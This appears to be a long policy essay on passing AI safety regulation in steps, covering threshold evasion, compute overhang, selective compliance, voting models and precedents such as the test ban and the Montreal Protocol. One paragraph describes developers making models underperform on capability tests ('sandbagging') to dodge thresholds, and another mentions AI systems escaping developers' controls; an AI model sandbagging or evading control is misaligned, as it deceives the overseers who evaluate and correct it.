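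Nobody has measured safety in the model's units, so the model cannot show that a particular bill would backfire. It is most relevant to laws that regulate how hospitals, lenders or employers use AI but put no duties on the companies that build it. A federal law that overrode state rules on building AI systems but kept state rules on using them would create this situation, unless it also gave developers substantial duties. The main federal proposals of December 2026 regulate frontier developers directly, so the risk of this kind of backfiring is a weak objection to them.

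### Staying outside the rule

A developer can also respond to a partial rule by making sure it doesn't apply to them. In her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose mainly fears that a pause would push research underground or abroad, weaken safety research and raise the chance of a sudden leap in ability. She also expects companies to exploit the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building models that stay under the size limit but are more capable for their size.

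Thresholds can miss dangerous models even when no developer is trying to evade them. *A Moving Target* (Leicht, July 2025) describes how the European Union added computing thresholds to its AI Act late in the process, and developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it do more computing when it answers a question. A threshold that counts only training computing misses these gains. Developers made this change because it worked, so it is not evidence of evasion, but it also gives a company facing a training limit another way to improve its models.

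A third way developers could respond is by improving their algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past algorithmic improvements researchers could still have discovered under various limits on computing. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this research dramatically. Caps might slow it only if they were 10 to 100 times lower than the amount of computing developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

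A regulator could set the threshold by what a model can do, but Leicht points out that developers might then train a model for the test or make it underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The classified hacking test in the White House order of June 2026 is harder to prepare for because developers have not seen it, but secrecy doesn't prevent sandbagging.

There is little public evidence so far that developers have shrunk training runs to stay below a legal limit. Many of the rules are new, and a company that did this would have no reason to announce it. Developers have much more reason to avoid a threshold that triggers a ban than one that triggers reporting duties, because a company that crosses a reporting threshold has to file documents but can keep training. A threshold that works well in an audit law may therefore fail in a pause.

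### A sudden jump when a pause ends

A pause on AI training may not stop chip production. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewing a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes the worry that hardware would keep improving during the pause and companies would rush to use the accumulated capacity when it ended. AI would then improve in one large jump, and researchers would lose the chance to find and fix problems in a series of slightly better models. People in this debate call the unused capacity a *compute overhang*.

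A reader commenting on another post, *Against argument from overhang risk*, estimates how much the size of training runs would jump after a three-year pause. The reader assumes that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing, that better algorithms would multiply this by another 64, and that companies would spend eight times as much on a single training run. The first run after the pause would then be effectively about 32,000 times larger.

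The post, written in August 2023, argues that a pause would also slow the growth of these inputs. Companies would invest less in chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the work delayed by the pause has to happen in sequence, so developers could not catch up immediately. If catching up took as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause, researchers would have just as much time with the intermediate models.

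This reply matters because if the pause halved the growth rate of all three inputs, the jump would be a factor of about 180 instead of 32,000. But demand for chips looks less likely to fall now than it did in 2023. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Companies also need chips to run their existing models for customers. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their computing to serve customers. That would be fairly simple to enforce, but companies could switch the same chips back to training the day the pause ended.

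*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, from December 2023, found that such jumps are uncommon, which is somewhat reassuring. Land speed records showed something like one, but it did not last. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though. When people stop working on a technology, they usually stop improving the things it needs as well, but chips would keep improving during an AI pause because they have many other uses.

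Even with a large jump, a pause might not be a mistake. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, and computing power doubles every six months whether or not developers pause. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the 75% chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because developers wait while their models are fairly harmless, then use their extra chips to get through the more dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after about month 12.8 raises the risk, because a more dangerous model is in use while everyone waits.

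These figures come from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. They depend on Gan's assumption that moving from one level of ability to the next is equally dangerous at any speed, which people who worry about an overhang would reject. Suppose developers normally advance 10 levels in 10 months, but after a pause they do it in five. If the monthly danger is proportional to speed, it doubles but lasts half as long, so the total stays the same. If it rises with the square of speed, it quadruples and the total doubles. The overhang argument therefore holds only if fast progress is more dangerous per step, as it might be if testers couldn't keep up.

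Gan's result also seems to conflict with the advice, described in *Pause For Thought*, to pause just before AI becomes dangerous. But that advice assumes that safety research becomes more productive as models improve, and Gan finds that late delays do better under that condition.

The effect of a pause also depends on how it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes it as plausible, but far from inevitable, that a ceiling on training would disappear suddenly, for instance because it expired or a new government repealed it. A ceiling that rose in stages would let developers use the extra chips gradually. Lawmakers could also limit how many chips companies accumulate. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* (2026) lists this as an open question for anyone designing a slowdown. The overhang argument is stronger against a pause that covers only large training runs than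 against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which also tracks chips and restricts research.

An overhang can weaken a pause before it ends. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has just stopped. After both have paused for two years, the follower has gained enough computing power to catch up in 5.74 months if it broke the agreement. The leader would therefore have less time to detect the breach and respond.

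### When only the careful firms comply

The other common objection is that a pause would mostly restrain the firms that need it least. *Pause For Thought* argues that the firms that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause would hurt them and achieve nothing. It might also raise the risk if their staff, customers and funding moved to less careful firms. The break-even calculation for training that moves abroad also applies here, with careless firms in place of foreign ones.

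Whether the objection applies to a particular step depends on enforcement. A law with serious penalties covers careless domestic firms too, and frontier training needs so many chips that a company would struggle to hide it. The objection is stronger against voluntary schemes, which can bind competitors unevenly. In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusing to sign doesn't prove that a company is careless. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty, and the AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

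Meta and xAI both signed the White House accord of September 2026, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that the accord will not slow the race because each company still gains as much by going faster. In one version of the paper's model, three companies compete for a prize that favours whoever finishes first, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Racing gets them through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, with no limit on speed, would cut the chance only to 53.6%.

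If just one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but not as much. That is better than the selective-compliance argument would lead us to expect, though much worse than a rule for everyone. Gan cautions that the rivals' response depends on how the prize works. The numbers are illustrative and depend on the same judgments as the overhang scenario.

Companies may also slow down without any rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that share the risk of a disaster. In one possible outcome, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader moves some distance beyond what is known to be safe and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the risk is high enough, this outcome is stable and constant racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects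 the other to do.

In their model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide how capable their systems are. Requiring firms to report test results could help, even though it forbids nothing, because a leader has less reason to keep racing if it can see how far behind its rival is. The requirement would have to cover systems that firms use internally, since a rival could otherwise hide its progress by delaying a release.

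## Work out what the step does to later votes

Once an audit law passes, legislators will compare a stricter AI bill with that law instead of with having no law. Some who found having no law intolerable may find the audit law good enough. But others may learn from the law that AI is more dangerous than they thought and become more willing to go further.

### Take it or leave it

The first of these effects comes from a standard model of voting. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, imagine an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend as much as possible but needs the voters' approval. She is the *agenda setter*, meaning that she alone decides what goes to a vote. The voters can accept her budget or fall back on the status quo, and each voter accepts any budget he likes at least as much as the fallback. If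 rejecting the budget would close the schools, voters will approve far more spending than they want. If rejecting it would leave the schools with a decent budget, voters can turn down a proposal that spends too much.

Romer and Rosenthal's other example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The better the old bridge is, the less voters will agree to spend on the new one. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the condition of the old one, as long as the new one was worth building.

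Oregon provided a test. Before 1987, a school district that lost its budget vote often had little or nothing to fall back on. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, find that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. It protected pupils but also made bigger budgets harder to pass. This shows that the mechanism is real, though we can infer little about Congress from the size of the effect, because school budgets come up every year and AI laws don't.

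### One step, one incident and a later vote

Suppose we place AI policies on a scale from 0 (no federal rules) to 100 (a full pause), with the strict regime at 90. The *pivotal legislator* is the member whose vote decides whether a proposal reaches the required majority. She has an ideal policy, r, and likes other policies less the further they are from it in either direction. If the status quo, s, is below her ideal, she will accept any increase up to

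2r − s,

which is as far above her ideal as the status quo is below it.

At first her ideal is 40 and the status quo is 0, so she would accept anything up to 80. But the committee in charge of AI bills will report nothing above 40, so the step is a law at 40. Later, after a serious incident, her ideal moves to 60 and the committee gets a chair who wants 90. Whether the chair can get a law at 90 depends on whether the law at 40 passed.

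| What happened to the step | Status quo | Pivotal legislator's ideal | Most she will accept | Bill at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | 0 | 60 | 120 | Passes |
| It passed and did not change her views | 40 | 60 | 80 | Fails |
| It passed, and living under it changed her views | 40 | 66 | 92 | Passes |

A limit of 120 is off the scale, so she would accept even a full pause if the alternative were no rules. In the second row, the step causes *foreclosure*, meaning that it makes the strict regime less likely later. It improves the status quo, so she has less to lose by voting no. In the third row, the step also changes what she wants, and that effect is larger. One campaigner may say that an audit law builds support for stricter rules, and another that it reduces the pressure for them. Both can be right, so they need to settle which effect is larger.

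A step at 40 lowers the limit by 40 points, and each point added to her ideal raises the limit by two, so the law would have to raise her ideal by 20 points to cancel the whole loss. Here five points are enough for her to accept 90, because without the step she would have accepted far more.

Without the step, the strict bill at 90 passes if her ideal is at least 45, but with the step her ideal has to be at least 65. So the step blocks the bill only if an incident leaves her ideal at 45 or above but below 65. A weaker step at 10 would block it only if her ideal ended up between 45 and 50. Small measures that mainly produce information, such as a duty to report incidents, therefore do little to block a stricter law later.

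Suppose her later ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80. The chance of getting the strict regime is then 58% if the step failed and 25% if it passed. If each policy is worth its number on the scale, the formula for judging a step gives 30 − 30, so passing the step is worth nothing. If living under the step adds 10 points to her ideal, the 25% becomes 42% and the step is worth about 8. If there is only an even chance that a strict chair ever takes over, the step is worth 20 even if it changes nobody's mind. This calculation leaves out compromises. In the table's second row, the chair could still pass a law at 80, which would satisfy some supporters of the strict regime but not those who think only a verified halt prevents a catastrophe.

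Foreclosure also depends on the chair's control of the agenda. If other members could amend the bill freely, they would pull it back towards 60 whether or not the step had passed. The pivotal legislator would also vote for 90 under any status quo if she came to want it herself. A step therefore forecloses only what a determined chair could have got from legislators who wanted less. Anyone who opposes a step on these grounds is counting on a future crisis, a friendly chair, and legislators whose only alternative to the chair's bill is a status quo they dislike.

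The legislator compares a new bill with the status quo as she sees it. Suppose a president signs a "landmark" AI law with great ceremony and then barely enforces it. The legislator may place the law at 40 even though it protects people no better than a law at 10. It would then block as many later bills as a strong law would, while doing much less good.

### Policies that nobody can move

In the US Senate, the member who can block a stricter law is usually different from the one who can block a weaker one. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel built a model of Congress on this fact, and David Brady and Craig Volden apply a version of it in *Revolving Gridlock*. Suppose we line up the 100 senators from the one who wants the weakest AI rules to the one who wants the strictest. Because ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, tightening the law needs the support of the 41st senator in the line, and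 loosening it needs the support of the 60th. If those two senators' preferred policies are at 30 and 55 on a scale of strictness, no policy between 30 and 55 can change in either direction. A presidential veto can widen this range.

A status quo of 0 lies outside the range, so Congress can act, since the 41st senator would accept anything up to 60 in its place. A step at 40 lies inside the range, so once it passes, it stays until senators change their minds, elections replace them, or the law loses its value.

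The minimum wage did lose value in the 1980s. A 1977 law had raised it in stages to $3.35 an hour by 1981. Liberal senators could have filibustered a cut and President Reagan could have vetoed an increase, so it stayed at $3.35 while prices rose. By 1989 it bought so little that most of Congress wanted to raise it, and the deadlock ended under a Republican president.

Inflation hurt low-paid workers but helped their employers, so conservatives were in no hurry to fix the law. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin 2016) focuses more on changes that make an old law worse for everyone, which it calls *decay*. When cars filled American cities in the early 20th century, the existing traffic rules could not prevent a surge in deaths, and all sides agreed that the rules needed updating. Decay can make it possible to change even a policy in the middle of Krehbiel's range. It also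 gives power to the agenda setter, who can offer to repair the law on condition that it moves closer to the policy she prefers.

AI laws may decay quickly, because developers keep improving models in ways that a training-compute threshold misses. Suppose the law at 40 becomes so outdated that the pivotal legislator, whose ideal is 60, likes it no better than a fresh law at 30. She will then accept anything up to 90, and the strict bill passes after all. An AI law may therefore block later changes for less time than a school budget rule does. But a chair who wants weaker rules could demand them in exchange for updating the law. Callander and Martin also find that, when one side notices the decay before the other, slow decay can go unrepaired for a long time, whereas a sudden crisis gets a quick response.

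### When to take less than is on offer

Romer and Rosenthal studied a single vote. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, add a second vote after an election. Whatever passes in the first vote is the status quo for the second, and nobody knows who will then set the agenda or cast the pivotal vote. A reformer who controls the agenda today has to decide whether to propose the largest reform a centrist will accept.

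She has a reason to hold back if her own side is likely to control both positions after the election, because a large reform now would remove the discontent that could later get a much larger one passed.

She also has a reason to hold back if her opponents are likely to control both. Suppose the next pivotal legislator's ideal is only 10. If the status quo is 40, that legislator will accept any reduction down to −20. Numbers below zero can stand for a federal law that overrides state AI rules and puts nothing in their place. If the status quo had stayed at 0, the legislator would have rejected such a law, because it would have moved policy further from 10. The step could therefore allow a backlash that leaves policy worse than before.

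If different sides are likely to control the two positions, little or nothing will pass after the election and today's law will stay in force. The reformer should then take as much as she can get.

The earlier example shows how much a chair might want to hold back. She wants 90, the status quo is 40 and the pivotal legislator's ideal is 60, so she could pass 80. Suppose the pivotal legislator is certain to keep her seat, but there is an even chance that a chair who wants 30 will take over the committee. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, a person's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from their ideal. If today's chair cares equally about the periods before and after the election, her best proposal under their formula is 75. A hostile successor could move a law from 80 to 40, but could move a law at 75 only to 45.

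A reformer should therefore take less than is on offer if she cares enough about the long run and if the same side, whether hers or the other, will probably control both the agenda and the pivotal vote. In the model, a reformer with good prospects stops short of even the centrist's ideal only if the pivotal legislator is much more likely to be keen on reform than hostile to it, and the reformer is likely enough to keep control of the agenda.

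In the United States, the filibuster often gives the pivotal vote to a senator who disagrees with the majority leader, so control is often split between them. In ordinary times, this split favours taking the step. That could change in the months after an AI disaster, when both the leader and the pivotal senator might want strict rules.

Opponents of reform can make the same calculation. If reformers are likely to control both positions after the election, opponents should offer a moderate reform now to prevent a drastic one, and they may even propose more than the reformers would. Buisseret and Bernhardt's best example is the British House of Lords. In 1958, a Conservative government let people without hereditary titles become members for life. Labour's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, complained that this put a "cloak of respectability" on an unreformed chamber. In 1969, a Labour government tried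 to weaken the hereditary members. Left-wing Labour MPs who wanted to abolish the Lords helped defeat the plan because they feared it would make the chamber last longer. A Conservative MP later wrote that his party's early reforms had protected the Lords from abolition. Politicians do reason this way, but it is much harder to show that they were right, because abolition might have failed anyway.

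In 2009, the American group TheClean.org opposed a bill to cap carbon emissions because it feared that the public would see the law as a "win" and stop pressing for more. The bill passed the House but died in the Senate, so nobody found out whether the fear was justified. Congress has not capped national carbon emissions since, which shows how long the wait for a stronger law can be.

If someone who has always opposed a pause backs an audit bill after a serious incident, he may be trying to prevent stronger regulation. That is a good reason to examine the bill and who is likely to hold power next, but the bill may still be worth having.

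### Interim deals and laws that are easy to repeal

Many reforms are a series of deals between the same two sides. *Policy Reform* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017) models this process, assuming that neither side can design an offer precisely. In each period, a deal that would benefit both sides comes up at random, and it replaces the current policy only if both accept. The two sides gradually approach a full settlement, but they sometimes reject a deal that both would prefer to the current policy. This happens because a lopsided deal leaves less to bargain over, and the side that gained more cannot credibly promise to compensate the other later.

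Suppose both sides value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, and every mutually beneficial deal is equally likely to come up. Acharya and Ortner's formulas imply that, with many rounds still to come, each side should accept only deals that give it at least half as much as the other side gains. A federal bill might be worth 10 to AI companies because it overrides state laws, and 3 to safety campaigners because it requires audits. The campaigners should reject it, even though they prefer it to no bill. They should accept a bill worth 6 to the companies and 4 to themselves.

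The more patient the two sides are, the more equal a deal has to be. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years have less reason to be patient, so they should be more willing to accept an uneven deal. The model doesn't include incidents that change what either side wants, and such incidents may matter more in AI than the order of the deals.

A legislator may also prefer a clumsy law to a better one because the clumsy law will be easier to repeal. In *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments*, Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2018) ask why governments so often control pollution with detailed rules when economists of both left and right recommend taxing it. They answer that the most reluctant party to a deal worries about being stuck with the law after conditions change. A conservative commentator they quote called a carbon tax a "one-way door". An inefficient law is less of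 a worry because even its supporters will agree to drop it once the need has passed.

Suppose an AI law needs the votes of both an enthusiast and a sceptic. AI looks dangerous this year, but there is an 80% chance that it will look safe next year, when the only vote will be on repeal. Repeal also needs both votes. This year they can choose a well-designed licence or a clumsy version that leaves each of them three points worse off.

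| Law | Value to enthusiast in a dangerous year | Value to enthusiast in a safe year | Value to sceptic in a dangerous year | Value to sceptic in a safe year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-designed licence | 10 | 2 | 4 | −8 |
| Clumsy licence | 7 | −1 | 1 | −11 |

The enthusiast would keep the well-designed licence even in a safe year, so the sceptic expects 4 + (0.2 × 4) − (0.8 × 8) = −1.6 from it and refuses. Both would repeal the clumsy licence in a safe year, so the sceptic expects 1 + (0.2 × 1) = 1.2 from it and accepts. The enthusiast expects 8.4 from the clumsy licence, compared with nothing from the well-designed one the sceptic refuses.

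Austen-Smith and colleagues find that when conditions are volatile and disagreement is moderate, legislators choose a worse law because it is easier to repeal. If the two sides nearly agreed, they would choose the better law, and if they were very far apart, they would not agree on when to repeal either one. Conditions in AI are volatile, so a sceptic who insists on a law that is easy to repeal may be sincere. A law that nobody much likes also restricts later choices less, because the pivotal legislator is more willing to replace it, including with something weaker.

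### How a law changes what people want

Buisseret and Bernhardt deliberately leave out the other half of the question, whether living under a law changes people's preferences. They point out that the makeup of a society usually takes several legislative cycles to change. Opinions about AI have moved much faster.

A step could change minds most directly by providing information. For example, an incident-reporting law would show legislators how often AI systems escape their developers' controls. Parameswaran, Sekeres and Goldblatt (2025), in *The Politics of the Slippery Slope*, model voters who undervalue a public programme until they experience it and then support a bigger one. Their summary, *The Slippery Slope*, gives the example of people who gained health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. An AI safety law would have more trouble building support this way, because a catastrophe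 that never happened is harder to notice than new insurance. A few years without serious incidents might persuade voters, perhaps correctly, that stricter rules are unnecessary.

Some people will anticipate these effects. Parameswaran and colleagues note that well-informed opponents may support a watered-down reform so that voters never learn to like the full version. Voters who wrongly think a reform is worthless may push for an exaggerated version, hoping that it will disappoint everyone and be repealed. Such voters could support an AI bill because its paperwork is needlessly heavy.

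A law can also create organisations that push for further legal changes. In a 2003 article, the law professor Eugene Volokh gives the example of legal marijuana companies, which would have the money and the motive to campaign for the right to advertise. A federal AI testing office could have a similar effect, because it would employ people who know what the newest models can do, and Congress would listen to their warnings. Companies that already follow a rule also have a reason to want it applied to their competitors, including foreign ones.

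These organisations may not support the final goal. Auditors might lobby against a pause, but they would have plenty of work under global licensing, so a step that creates a strong auditing profession is better preparation for licensing than for a pause. Officials who hope to work for a developer one day may also come to share developers' views, which political scientists call *capture*.

Having one law may make the next seem more normal. Volokh suggests that people partly infer what the law should be from what it already is, and that they tend to avoid options that look extreme. In his example, a total handgun ban looks drastic when the leading alternatives are no ban and a ban on small, cheap handguns. Once the narrow ban is in force, the total ban can become the middle option between the current law and a ban on all firearms. Similarly, after an audit law passes, licensing might look like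 the moderate choice between audits and a pause. A victory can also encourage activists. When New York repealed its state prohibition law in 1923, opponents of national Prohibition began to think they could win, according to a history Volokh cites.

But a victory may also lead activists to stop campaigning. *Sticky Slopes* (Schraub, 2012) is named for cases in which a movement's victory blocks its further goals. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite Gupta's finding that continued gains can make a cause seem less urgent and reduce its support. Lawyers for the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, took this danger seriously. When the authorities in one Mississippi community closed its segregated school, the lawyers would not help the residents merely to reopen it. They offered support only for a lawsuit seeking full desegregation, which the residents then filed.

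Schraub warns that people sometimes use this argument to hide less respectable reasons for opposing a measure, and adds that movements can fight over what a past victory means. Campaigners could present an audit law as Congress's admission that frontier AI is dangerous, while the companies would probably present it as proof that the problem is under control.

Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, reviewed 65 studies of how policies affect the public and found that the effects vary widely. They are larger for political participation and engagement than for other outcomes. In experiments, telling people that a policy works raises their support for it only slightly. A campaigner therefore has more reason to expect an AI law to create active supporters than to change most voters' minds. Active supporters may still be enough, because a few well-organised groups can matter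 more to a pivotal legislator than a small shift in the polls.

### Signs of each effect

If a law forecloses stricter ones by improving the status quo, legislators will describe the same ideal policy as before but vote against strict bills they would once have accepted. If it changes their preferences, the policy they describe will change too. To tell these effects apart, it helps to ask legislators, before and after the step, what law they would write and whether they would vote for a particular strict bill.

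Other signs are public:

| Where to look | Sign that the step is helping | Sign that it is getting in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Sponsors of stricter bills cite them | Opponents cite a lack of reports as proof that current law is enough |
| The new agency | Staff ask Congress for power to block releases | Staff defend the existing scheme and leave for jobs with developers |
| Regulated companies | They lobby to extend the rules to competitors | They cite their compliance as a reason for no further rules |
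| Campaign groups | Membership and donations grow after the law passes | Both fall even though incidents continue |

None of these signs proves much alone, since a new incident could produce several of them without the law. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* reports on a study that dealt with a similar problem by tracking the same people's views of the Affordable Care Act from 2010 to 2014. The study looked at the act's burdens, such as taxes, as well as its benefits. Researchers could do the same with AI by tracking the views of legislators in states with frontier safety laws, such as California, New York and Illinois, and in states without them. They should compare how much each group's views change, because legislators in states that passed such laws probably favored regulation more to begin with.

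The main federal proposals of December 2026 still went further than those states' laws and the White House accord. This suggests that the earlier steps had not ended support for stricter rules, although serious AI incidents that summer had also given legislators new reasons to want them.

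## Check the judgement against earlier step-by-step regimes

Governments have regulated dangerous technologies in steps before, so legislators can compare their predictions about an AI bill with what happened after earlier first steps. For each case, we can ask what strict rules were the goal, what the first step changed, what happened next, and how much of that the step caused. The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened without the step. Strict rules that followed a weak law might have come anyway, and a long delay may have had other causes.

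### Nuclear tests moved underground

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to all nuclear tests in 1954. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating one by the end of the decade. President Kennedy tried again in 1962 and 1963, but the two sides could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The Americans wanted about seven a year, and the Soviets would accept two or three. Inspections mattered because the instruments of the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

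Underground tests were much harder to detect from a distance than tests in the air, under water or in space, so the negotiators left them out of the ban. This removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil. The negotiators then reached agreement in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The partial ban largely stopped the tests it covered. The table adds up yearly figures from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997).

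| Years | Tests in the atmosphere or under water | Underground tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | 461 | 141 | 602 |
| 1964–1996 | 69 | 1,377 | 1,446 |

The National Security Archive calls the treaty a significant public health success because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests. France and China, which had not signed, carried out all 69 later atmospheric tests. But testing overall did not slow down. By the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, countries carried out about 46 tests a year from 1951 to 1963 and about 52 a year from 1964 to 1990. The earlier average includes both a pause of almost three years and a record 178 tests in 1962, so the small rise means little. The Soviet Union carried out only two underground tests before 1964 and 494 afterwards. The United States was already testing more underground than in the air by 1962,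 so it could easily replace the atmospheric tests it gave up.

A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that it would make the American arsenal harder to modernise and that other countries could cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

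Even so, the treaty's monitoring network is running, and only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century. The restraint may not last. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. The United States had not resumed testing by September 2026.

People disagree about whether the partial ban delayed the full one. The encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says international pressure for a full ban fell once the most visible tests had stopped, which would be a case of foreclosure. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the partial ban laid the groundwork for the 1996 treaty. Both effects could be real. The partial ban committed its members to seek an end to all tests, but Kennedy also won over his generals and doubtful senators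 by promising a vigorous underground testing programme, which worked against a full ban.

However, the talks on a full ban had broken down before the partial ban existed, over a problem the partial ban did not create. A full ban became easier to reach when seismologists got better at detecting explosions and the Cold War ended. The partial ban probably weakened the campaign for a full one, but there is little reason to think a full ban was achievable in 1963. The clearest argument for the partial ban is that it reduced fallout, which was good in itself. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says it also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

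An AI law that covered only publicly released models would leave a similar gap, because developers could keep using more capable models internally. Verification may also be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that arms control is a good model for AI rules but not for enforcing them, because "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". This argument is stronger for research on algorithms than for frontier training, which needs thousands of chips. The test-ban talks suggest that better ways of detecting violations from a distance can succeed where demands for inspections have failed.

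### Ozone cuts became a phase-out

In 1974, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The strict aim was to stop making them. In 1985, an international convention committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFC production or use.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went further. Richer countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. Developing countries got ten more years. These cuts were too small to stop chlorine in the atmosphere from rising. But in London in June 1990, less than three years after agreeing to the first cuts, the members adopted the strict aim of phasing out CFCs, with a deadline of 2000. In 1992 they brought the date for richer countries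 forward to 1996.

It took so little time partly because a clause lets the members tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, which binds every member, including those that voted against it. In the 1987 text, the majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. The members changed this condition in London to require majorities among both developing and richer countries.

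No country has to ratify such a change. Adding a new chemical, however, takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting used both routes. It tightened the limits on CFCs under the clause and added methyl chloroform, a solvent, by amendment. In practice the members have agreed on adjustments by consensus, but any country considering holding out knows that the others could outvote it.

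The producers' interests also changed. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had cut back its research into substitutes in the early 1980s, when further American rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it endorsed international limits and said that it could develop substitutes within about five years if there was a market for them. CFCs were cheap, and many companies could make them. The substitutes would sell for more, and fewer companies had the expertise to make them, so DuPont could profit from a global phase-out. Some customers, such as electronics companies, found alternatives themselves, learning to clean circuit boards with other solvents or to make boards that needed no cleaning.

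The 1987 cuts helped because manufacturers could then count on a market for substitutes, but new scientific findings also contributed to what followed. Two weeks after the signing, scientists who had flown through the Antarctic ozone hole reported strong evidence that chlorine was causing it. In March 1988, an expert panel led by NASA found that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Governments would probably have tightened the rules after such findings even without the protocol, but they would have had to negotiate from scratch. The protocol gave them a regular meeting, a review already scheduled for 1990 and a way to change the limits quickly.

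The protocol also made it harder for production to move to countries outside it, because members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members. In London the members set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

The ozone case is the most encouraging precedent for hoping that a modest AI law will lead to a strict regime, but it depended on substitutes. After the phase-out, DuPont could still sell refrigerants to the same customers. A frontier developer under a pause could keep selling its existing models, but it would have nothing to sell in place of its next one. A licence is closer to the ozone case, because a developer that could meet the safety standard would gain if its competitors could not.

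### Four state bills on frontier AI

California's SB 1047, sponsored by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first of these bills to reach a governor's desk, and it went furthest. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. If the strict aim is a licence or a pause, all four bills are steps towards it, but only SB 1047 and the original version of New York's bill would have barred a dangerous release.

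| Bill | Outcome | Main duties of developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Write a safety plan before training; be able to shut the model down; withhold it if the risk is unreasonable; hire an outside auditor every year; report incidents within 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
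| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Publish safety practices; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers; hire an independent auditor every year |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice, and in a June 2025 report they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener used the report to shape SB 53, which left out SB 1047's shutdown, audit and release provisions. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

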